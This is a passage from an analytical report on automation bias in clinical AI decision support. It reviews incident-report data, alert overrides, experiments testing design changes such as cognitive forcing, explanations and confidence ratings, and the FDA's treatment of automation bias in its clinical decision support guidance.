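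The European panel also cites two studies without random assignment, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Such comparisons need more caution because radiologists may choose when to use the AI, as some did in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

### Incident reports

Incident reports could show who followed wrong advice and what happened next. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving medical devices, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. However, most reports about AI devices describe failures other than people following wrong advice.

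Between 2015 and October 2021, the database received at least 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, most of which described mechanical faults such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Researchers attributed 25 of the 266 reports mainly to an error by the algorithm and 18 to the way somebody used the device. Ten of those 18 (56%) involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports of device faults. But 11 of the 18 involved mistakes in operating the device, such as choosing the wrong settings or accidentally moving the target of a radiotherapy plan, rather than accepting bad advice.

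The reports closest to automation bias concern five people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack. The monitor reported a normal rhythm. It can recognise certain irregular rhythms but cannot detect a heart attack, so its output may have been correct. One user took the result to mean nothing was wrong and delayed seeking help. This was something like an omission error, because the user relied on the absence of a warning about a problem the device could not detect. At least two others sought help without delay. The manufacturer called these events user errors because its instructions stated the limitation.

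The figure of 18 could easily be too low or too high as an estimate of automation bias. The researchers assigned each event one main cause, but a commission error has two: the wrong output and the person's decision to follow it. If a nurse gives a wrong insulin dose that software calculated, the event may count only as an algorithm error, and the totals then omit her decision to accept the dose. The reports also include 11 near misses in which people prevented harm, for example by catching an overdose of insulin or radiation that software had calculated. Successful checks like these are probably under-reported because nobody was hurt.

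In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found further problems in 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, and 73% did not state whether the person reporting was a health professional. In one case, a patient received a reassuring result from a heart-scan analysis and later had serious chest pain. The company traced the incorrect result to a human analyst, not its software, but the database still lists the event as an injury. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), researchers judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of 429 reported events, and could not tell for another 148 because the reports had too little information.

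Much bad advice never produces a reportable event. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80% when she doesn't have it. Her case alone doesn't show a malfunction, since one in five patients given that figure should be healthy. The fault would show only across many patients, such as if the software gave 80% to each of 100 people and only 30 had the disease. A doctor who treated one of the other 70 would have relied on badly calibrated advice but had nothing to report. Staff may also fail to connect an injury with a device, not know how to report it, or work where reporting is rare (*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*).

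Even a complete set of reports would not give a rate. To know how often people follow wrong advice, one needs

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which a person followed wrong advice}}{\text{all cases in which the system gave wrong advice}}$$

Incident reports can't show how often people follow wrong recommendations, because they capture only some of those cases and don't record how many wrong recommendations the system made. Ten reports might come from 20 wrong recommendations, which would be alarming, or from 20,000. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events for 36 devices and none for the other 95% of the devices it covered. Those other devices may be safe, but hospitals may also have used them rarely or failed to report problems.

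For the same reason, a rising number of reports does not show that devices are becoming more dangerous. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a special report on surgical devices, describes a growing number of injury claims as manufacturers rush to add AI to their products. More products and more operations would produce more claims even if the risk per operation stayed the same.

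Recalls are limited as evidence in similar ways. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated risk of recall at any given time about 3.3 times that of other devices, with a plausible range of 0.97 to 10.71 times. Incorrect use also covers far more than automation bias. For example, in the reports that Babic and colleagues read, one user had put an expired test strip into a glucose meter.

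In Britain, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examines how work and equipment contribute to harm, which could reveal more than a short incident report. HSSIB's interim chief executive wrote in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it had recently launched an investigation of ambient voice technology in hospitals, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it could add an invented symptom to the record or omit an allergy. In September 2026, the investigation was still too new to show how often that happens.

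### Overridden alerts

Clinicians using prescribing systems show the opposite pattern and dismiss most of the advice they receive. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians treating outpatients overrode about 53% of medication alerts. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and judged only about half appropriate.

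Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because there are too many of them. If one alert in 20 matters, a doctor who dismisses all of them without reading is right 95% of the time, and each harmless dismissal strengthens the habit, but she will also dismiss the one that matters. High override rates may therefore reflect the software's behaviour as much as the doctor's. For example, alerts from one sepsis model more than doubled in the weeks after US hospitals admitted their first Covid patients, because the model could not reliably distinguish bacterial sepsis from the new disease.

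A doctor who overrides most alerts can still show automation bias, because override rates cover only the cases in which the software gives a warning. She may dismiss nine out of ten interaction warnings and still assume that a prescription is safe when no warning appears. Radiologists using the mammography software showed both behaviours. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, for every 1,000 women the software would help radiologists find one more cancer but would also produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly all the marks they saw. Yet a large reader study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues found that radiologists were less likely to call certain visible abnormalities suspicious when the software had not marked them.

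Override rates also depend on how the software presents its advice. A doctor has to act to dismiss a pop-up, and may resent the interruption, but she accepts a pre-filled dose by doing nothing. A hospital that recorded thousands of overrides for the pop-ups and none for the dose could wrongly conclude that its doctors are sceptical of software, when they are mainly tired of interruptions.

### Whether field and laboratory evidence agree

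Field data are consistent with the laboratory findings but do not confirm their size. In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with the software caught roughly 16 percentage points fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than readers without it, after a crude correction for differences between the groups. If the software left one cancer in eight unmarked, that effect would lower overall sensitivity by two points, ignoring any gain on the marked cancers. Lehman and colleagues found a two-point difference in practice but could not distinguish it from chance. The match is encouraging but weak, because the one-in-eight figure is an assumption and any gain on marked cancers would have narrowed the difference.

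The same effect would barely show in MASAI's totals. On the estimates above, about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women would get less than the software's top score, and two radiologists without AI would catch about 40% of them. If that share fell by 16 percentage points, radiologists would miss roughly one more cancer for every 4,000 women screened. The trial found more than five additional cancers in the same number of women. Laboratory evidence of substantial automation bias is therefore compatible with field evidence of a large overall benefit.

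This reassurance applies to breast screening, where the software is accurate and programmes follow up the women they clear. It doesn't automatically extend to a chatbot that a doctor consults about a rare disease, or to a sepsis model that performs worse than its developer claimed. Even research on software in routine use may not test for automation bias. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) describes a simulated task in which 231 emergency physicians used software that their hospital had used for about 18 months. In 62% of the cases where physicians had initially missed a collapsed lung, they ordered a CT scan after seeing the AI's correct alert. The researchers included no wrong outputs, so the experiment does not show whether physicians would have followed them.

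### Data that would settle the size of the effect

Screening programmes could report how many cancers radiologists catch at each level of the AI's score. A large fall in detection among low-scoring cancers would be evidence of over-reliance, provided that comparable women had the same number of readers without AI. Reviewers could also examine interval cancers alongside the AI output that the radiologist saw at the time. In the review of 46 interval cancers, the AI had marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. If radiologists had seen those marks during screening, reviewers could distinguish cancers that radiologists dismissed despite a correct mark from those they missed when the AI marked the wrong place.

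To establish an unaided baseline, a programme could hide the AI's output from the first reader in a random sample of examinations and show it to a later reader, so that no woman loses the protection of the software. Comparing first readings with and without the output would isolate its influence. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women that used matched pairs to compare one reader using the older software with two readers working without it. Pairing lets researchers identify cancers that only one arrangement catches, but the cause of each miss is unclear because the number of readers also differed.

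Such a study would need about 130 low-scoring cancers in each group to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a fall from 40% to 24% in the share that radiologists catch. At 1.6 of these cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 160,000 women in total, about 50% more than in MASAI. National programmes screen enough women to do this, but a single hospital would have to pool its data with others.

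Outside screening, hospitals could have independent experts review a random sample of cases in which clinicians accepted or rejected the software's advice, without telling the experts what the advice or the decision was. Checking only complaints would miss wrong advice that nobody noticed. For each sampled case, the hospital would need the recommendation, the clinician's decision, the evidence available at the time and the eventual outcome. It would also need to test separately for loss of skill after long use of AI, which is a different harm from automation bias. If unaided performance fell over several years, a comparison with current unaided clinicians would make the software look more helpful than it was.

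## Tests of design changes meant to reduce automation bias

Design changes to the software or its workflow are meant to make people reject more of its wrong advice. A change that only makes people warier will also make them reject more correct advice, so a good test measures how often they reject each kind. Many researchers have measured only one of these rates or reported a single overall score.

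### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that checklists and diagnostic time-outs in those fields interrupt people before they act on a first impression. If users have to answer before the software's advice appears, they can compare the advice with their own opinion, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

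In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, another made participants wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

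| Share of answers naming the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Participants followed 64% of the wrong suggestions when they saw them immediately and 48% with cognitive forcing. Wrong suggestions shown immediately lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. Even with cognitive forcing, people would have done much better on those questions without the AI.

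Forcing barely changed accuracy across all questions, which suggests that it also led participants to miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants named the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, likewise describe forcing in this experiment as reducing reliance on correct predictions. The five-point difference is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

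A small loss on right advice matters because most products are right most of the time. Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $G$ the accuracy that a design response gains when the advice is wrong, and $L$ the accuracy it loses when the advice is right. The response raises overall accuracy only if

$$eG>(1-e)L$$

If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the system is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the system is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the system were wrong 5% of the time and people reacted in the same way, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. But if the true loss were only one point, forcing would break even at that error rate. A regulator would need to know which loss is closer to the truth, and the experiment was too small to determine this. Forcing could also be worthwhile below the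 break-even point if errors caused by wrong advice did more harm than the errors that right advice prevents.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the advice was wrong, so a developer who chose a design by user satisfaction could easily pick the less safe one. Forcing designs also take time. In one of the breast screening studies, radiologists spent an average of 21 seconds on an examination without AI. A compulsory 30-second wait would more than double that time unless they read the images during the wait.

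Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. After wrong advice, those people chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by roughly 20 percentage points at identifying the ingredient alone, so the difference between them may be small.

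The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but each participant used only two designs and saw only three wrong suggestions with each, so this does not show that the designs work equally well. The experiment therefore does not justify a rule that specifically requires users to answer first.

Tests on clinicians are less direct. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. In the breast ultrasound study, readers who answered first stayed closer to their unaided assessments, which would preserve their errors as well as their correct answers.

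*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and links this to alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who must enter a diagnosis for every patient before seeing the software's may start typing the first plausible word. The software would then record an independent answer even though she had not thought about the case.

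### Explanations

Explanations should help people reject wrong advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations (images highlighting what had influenced the model), and 231 saw the predictions alone.

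Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. This difference of about two points could be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that such explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model.

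According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who looked closely could have concluded that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of disease, but she would also have had to treat the odd highlighting as a reason to reject the diagnosis. Doctors may not examine explanations closely even when they notice a problem. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a study in a simulated intensive care unit, doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but did not pay appreciably more attention to the explanations.

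Other tests of highlighted images are also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three successive conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The gain from adding the highlighting was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had had the most practice by then.

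Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, and accept the advice when checking doesn't seem worth it. An explanation should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

In one study, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted a smaller share of the AI's wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

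A second experiment replaced the drawn path with written directions, such as "left, left, up". Participants followed wrong advice more often with the directions than with the drawing, and about as often as with no explanation. The directions described the same route, but participants had to trace every step themselves to check it. The drawing therefore helped because it reduced the work of checking.

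In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer. A real product could rarely offer this help, because software that can mark its own mistake can usually avoid it. The result still suggests that people reject advice when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

AI explanations in medicine are seldom as easy to check as a path through a maze. The path shows everything needed to check the AI's answer, and a single crossed wall proves the path wrong. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows the doctor where the software found something, but she still has to decide whether the patch is pneumonia. Explanations would be easier to check if they pointed to facts that settle the question, such as the line in a patient's record that lists an allergy.

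Language models can also write out their reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy more than other formats did. This fits the effort-based account, because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan and may spot a false one. But fluent reasoning can also persuade, and *Who Does What?* warns that explanations may lead people to accept wrong predictions if they believe the text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

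These results explain why reviews find no consistent effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change the performance of people working with AI. Ziadeh and Knoche found that model cards, which describe a system's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias in some studies but showed no effect in others. A requirement that systems explain their advice would cover both the drawn path and the written directions, although only the drawn path reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed.

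### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence figure should direct users to the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the software errs in 10 of 100 cases and labels 20 as uncertain. If 8 of the errors are among those 20, a user who checks only the labelled cases can catch most of the errors. If the labels are unrelated to accuracy, the 20 cases will contain about 2 errors, and the user may accept the other 8 more readily because they aren't labelled as uncertain. In the radiographers' experiment, the software gave one wrong verdict with a confidence of 99.3%.

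Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of their software that displayed its confidence level when that level was low. Participants did not do significantly better with this version than with the explanation alone. The advice was wrong on only three questions in each block, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

A newer trial on physicians had a better result. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, randomised 72 physicians with AI training. They worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically important errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the reasoning. The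 group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This is the most relevant evidence for chatbots, but the single score does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, used more right advice or did both. The trial also tested two changes together. The rating for each case came from three other language models, so the physicians were in effect getting further opinions as well as a prompt to be careful. Other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. If all three made the same mistake as the first model, the light would be green, which could make the physician trust the advice more. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a product that is usually right.

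Telling users how accurate a system is overall may help them about as much as explaining its advice in each case. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants saw either the system's performance figures or one of two kinds of explanation. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of the infections, compared with 10% when participants used a conventional scoring rule. Performance figures are also easier for a developer to provide and for an inspector to verify. But like the score in the physicians' trial, these averages do not show how people responded when the advice was wrong.

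### Lists, and information without a recommendation

The evidence for having software offer a list of options is weak. A list leaves more of the decision to users, who might think harder because they have to compare the options. But in the experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a list of possible diagnoses raised radiologists' risk of following wrong advice. The difference between a list and a single recommendation also matters legally, because the US Food and Drug Administration's policy on decision-support software addresses single recommendations.

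A list can mislead by appearing complete. If a doctor considers three diagnoses and the software offers ten, she may assume the right one is among them. If it isn't, choosing carefully from the list will not help her. A list is also harder to refute than a single diagnosis, because she must rule out every entry to know the software has failed.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial designed to include such failures. Twenty-two physicians read 16 cases. Half of the physicians also had an AI's list of ten diagnoses for each case, and the list omitted the right diagnosis in eight cases. The other physicians had no list, so the trial cannot show whether a list is safer than a single recommendation. To find out, researchers would have to show the same clinicians both right and wrong diagnoses, each once by itself and once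 among alternatives.

Software can also give information and make no recommendation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* came close to testing this with intensive care doctors, who chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They saw each patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested dose, or that dose with an explanation. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions significantly, but the other doctors' doses did not, and adding an explanation did not increase the AI's influence. So people may defer less to information than to advice. The experiment did not compare the effects of right and wrong doses, however, so the result could also mean that people benefit less from information.

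In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians used decision-support software before making a diagnosis. They were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. As in the mammogram experiment, part of this gap is the benefit of correct suggestions. Still, giving the support earlier evidently did not stop clinicians from following it.

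The experiment on AI-based hiring in *Check the box!* varied how much the software summarised its data about applicants. Participants who saw highly summarised data spent less time on the part of the screen that displayed it. The researchers therefore recommend summarising the data less. But a short summary also takes less time to read, so the extra time participants spent on the detailed version is weak evidence that they made better use of it.

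### The AI as a second reader

When the AI is used as a second reader, the clinician examines the image before seeing the software's marks, just as users in an answer-first design give their own answer before seeing the AI's. This should keep her from ending her search because the software has marked nothing, but she may still dismiss a suspicious spot when she sees that the software didn't mark it.

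In a simulation by Cırıl and colleagues, emergency physicians judged 20 chest X-rays before and after seeing the AI's marks. The share of subtle collapsed lungs that they either recognised at first or investigated with a CT scan rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. These figures may be unreliable because 30% of the responses were logically inconsistent, such as reporting a collapsed lung and then crediting the AI with making a scan unnecessary. The experiment also cannot show whether a second-reader design reduces automation bias, because the AI was always right and nobody saw its marks from the start.

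Telling people to examine a case before they see the software's output is weaker than making them do so. The mammogram readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films first, and they still seemed to miss more of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Software can enforce the order by withholding its marks until the reader has recorded a finding, although it can't make the reader search thoroughly before recording one.

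ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish screening study, went further by hiding the AI's result from both first readers. This prevents automation bias in their readings, though radiologists at the later consensus meeting may still defer to the AI. Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that reading with AI was no worse than conventional double reading at detecting cancers in routine screening. Hiding the AI's result from first readers is therefore the only response discussed here with good evidence from real work. However, the study did not compare this approach with showing radiologists the AI's output from the start.

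These safeguards take more time and staff. Reading with the AI's marks visible from the start is faster in several studies, and in the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening detected more cancers with much less reading. A hospital that buys AI because it has too few radiologists may be unable to keep two readers for every examination. If the AI can add suspicious cases but never remove them, more healthy women's scans also go to a consensus meeting unless the programme sets the threshold carefully.

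### Warnings, training and accountability

Hospitals and employers can respond in several ways without changing the software. The cheapest is a warning, which is also the simplest way to promote the awareness of automation bias that the EU's AI Act requires. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI with a systematic bias helped with the first 60 pictures, and participants classified the last 25 alone.

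In the first experiment, with 175 university students, telling participants that the AI was "20% wrong" reduced the share of wrong advice they followed more than telling them it was "80% correct". In the second, a general warning about errors and bias made participants less likely to repeat the AI's characteristic mistake once the AI was no longer available. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI, and the warned participants with AI still made more errors than this group.

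These experiments provide little evidence about the harm warnings might do, because the task was easy enough to do well without help. A participant who ignored the AI entirely would have done almost as well, but a doctor who ignored it when facing a hard diagnosis could do much worse. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song, in which information about an AI's performance made people less likely to accept its recommendations, whether the wording was positive or negative. A general fall in acceptance would mean that people rejected more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice.

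The hiring experiment compared information about errors with a reminder of responsibility. *Check the box!* reports that participants told about possible system errors checked the software's output more thoroughly on several measures, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation may arise because conscientious people both check more and judge applicants better, regardless of what they are told. Telling participants about errors also made them rate their own decisions more highly, which is much weaker evidence that the information helped than better choices would be.

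Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, which is different from only being reminded that they are responsible. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Both results suggest that people check more when errors have consequences for them. A hospital could apply this by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations, but a doctor who fears blame for following the software may also refuse advice that would have helped her patient.

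There is little direct evidence that training reduces automation bias. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled AI-trained physicians, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The exercise in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* also had no untrained group. In it, 185 medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then diagnosed a case more accurately with a chatbot than before they used it.

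Trainers could also plant errors so that people learn from experience that the software fails. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early became less inclined to follow it, but warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to do so. People may also learn less from repeated exposure than one would expect. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they received feedback after every case.

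### Which responses a rule could specify

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Most tests of design changes do not report them separately, so the fourth column of this table has few figures.

| Response | Best evidence | Effect on wrong advice followed | Effect on right advice followed | Tested in real work? |
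|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or requesting the advice | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 laypeople | Fell from 64% to 48% | Probably fell slightly | No |
| Highlighted images as explanations | Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians | No clear change | Accuracy 1.5 points higher than with advice alone | No |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Fell in the hardest mazes | Unknown, but overall accuracy rose | No |
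| Accuracy ratings for each case | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians | Unknown, but overall score rose 7.6 points | Unknown | No |
| A list instead of one recommendation | *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists | Higher risk with a list | Unknown | No |
| Information instead of advice | *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors | Unknown | Unknown | No |
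| AI hidden from the first readers | ScreenTrustCAD, breast screening | None possible in the first readings | None possible in the first readings | Yes |
| Warnings about errors | Vicente and Matute, three experiments | Fell, but errors stayed above the unaided level | Unknown | No |
| Training | Qazi and colleagues, trained physicians | Unknown, no untrained group | Unknown | No |
| Exposure to errors | Studies cited by Vicente and Matute | Fell after early failures | May also fall | No |
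| Accountability or payment for accuracy | Skitka and colleagues; Vasconcelos and colleagues | Fell | Unknown | No |

The evidence does not support requiring any one of these designs in all decision-support software. It is strong enough for a narrower rule in breast screening, where a regulator could specify hiding the AI's output during the first reading as an acceptable way to prevent over-reliance. The regulator should not make this compulsory, because radiologists in the MASAI trial also found more cancers, and they were shown the AI's output.

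A regulator could also require developers to state how often their software is wrong and in which kinds of cases. Users need this information anyway, and the experiments on warnings suggest that it helps a little. The experiments don't suggest that it is sufficient protection.

Having users answer before they see the software's advice has the best experimental support of the general-purpose designs, but it is a poor default for software that is rarely wrong because users may reject correct advice. A rule could ask developers to test this design on their own product. Requiring explanations, confidence figures or lists would be premature unless the rule specified what users must be able to do with them, because only some versions of each help.

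## How the US Food and Drug Administration treats automation bias

The FDA uses the concept of automation bias mainly to decide which clinical decision support (CDS) software it will regulate as a medical device. It does not require developers to adopt any particular design to prevent the bias. Developers may need the FDA's permission before selling software that counts as a device, but not before offering other CDS software to hospitals.

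### The four criteria

Congress drew this line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. In its current guidance, the FDA (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
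3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Software that analyses mammograms, X-rays or tissue slides fails criterion 1, so it is a device whether or not its users over-rely on it. The dispute about automation bias therefore concerns software that works from records, symptoms and test results, such as a language model that suggests a diagnosis from a written case. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is always a device, because criterion 3 covers only professionals.

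The FDA usually does not regulate prescribing alerts. It lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can meet all four criteria. Yet when this kind of software failed in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, it caused many omission errors. The criteria sort products by their inputs and the kind of advice they give, which poorly predict how much automation bias the products cause.

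Criterion 4 is the only one that mentions reliance. It depends on what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, so a developer can meet it without showing how clinicians behave. This leaves a gap, because people who show automation bias often could have checked the advice and didn't. For example, the pilots who shut down a working engine knew of five other indicators they could have checked.

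The Act also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under regulation if the Secretary finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary does this by issuing a final order after giving notice and taking comments.

### What device status requires

A developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling a device. The usual route is the 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI products from review. The FDA replied that a manufacturer that already holds a clearance may still lack the skills to develop later devices properly.

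Developers may also have to test how people use a device. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA recommends that they identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and have at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group perform them in realistic conditions. Interpreting a device's recommendation could be a critical task, so this testing is the FDA's most obvious chance to look for automation bias before a product reaches patients.

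Such a test can't detect commission errors unless some of the recommendations are wrong. Even if each of 15 users sees one wrong recommendation, and one user in ten would follow it, there is a 21% chance ($0.9^{15}$) that none of them will. A test of this size can show that a screen confuses people, but it can't give a useful estimate of how often clinicians will follow wrong recommendations.

In January 2025 the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI-enabled device software for comment. It covers what developers should submit and how they should manage a product after it goes on sale. Because the guidance concerns devices, even a final version would not apply to software that the Cures Act exempts. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software.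 The CDS guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists a document of the same name among the agency's existing policies, which leaves developers unsure what clinical evidence the FDA expects.

### The 2019 draft and the 2022 guidance

The FDA first tried to sort software by how much harm it could do. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support CDS Software* (2019) explains that commenters had criticised a 2017 draft for ignoring the harm a product might cause if it malfunctioned. The agency responded in September 2019 with a revised draft, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019). The draft relied on a framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, and distinguished software that "drives" clinical decisions from software that only "informs" them. According to an industry petition summarised in Enzyme's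 *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023), the draft did not mention automation bias.

The final version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* of September 2022, based its argument on automation bias instead. The FDA defined automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, and said it results in errors of commission and omission. It argued that users are more likely to accept a suggestion without considering other information when the software gives a single answer than when it gives a list. It also argued that urgency makes the problem worse because users have too little time to consider anything else. The FDA concluded that software that gives a single answer or supports an urgent decision directs clinicians instead of supporting them, and so fails criterion 3.

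Under the resulting test, as described in Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), software had to offer information and options, give no specific output or directive, play no part in time-critical decisions, and not replace the clinician's judgement to meet criterion 3. The law firm Goodwin (2022) said the FDA had significantly expanded its interpretation of the criterion, and Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* warned that various products eligible for exemption under the 2019 draft no longer qualified.

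The argument has two weak steps. The first is the claim that lists are safer than single answers. The evidence for this is thin, and in one experiment a list raised radiologists' risk of following wrong advice. The second is drawing a legal conclusion from psychology. People may follow a single recommendation too readily, but it is still a recommendation in the ordinary sense, and criterion 3 covers software that provides recommendations.

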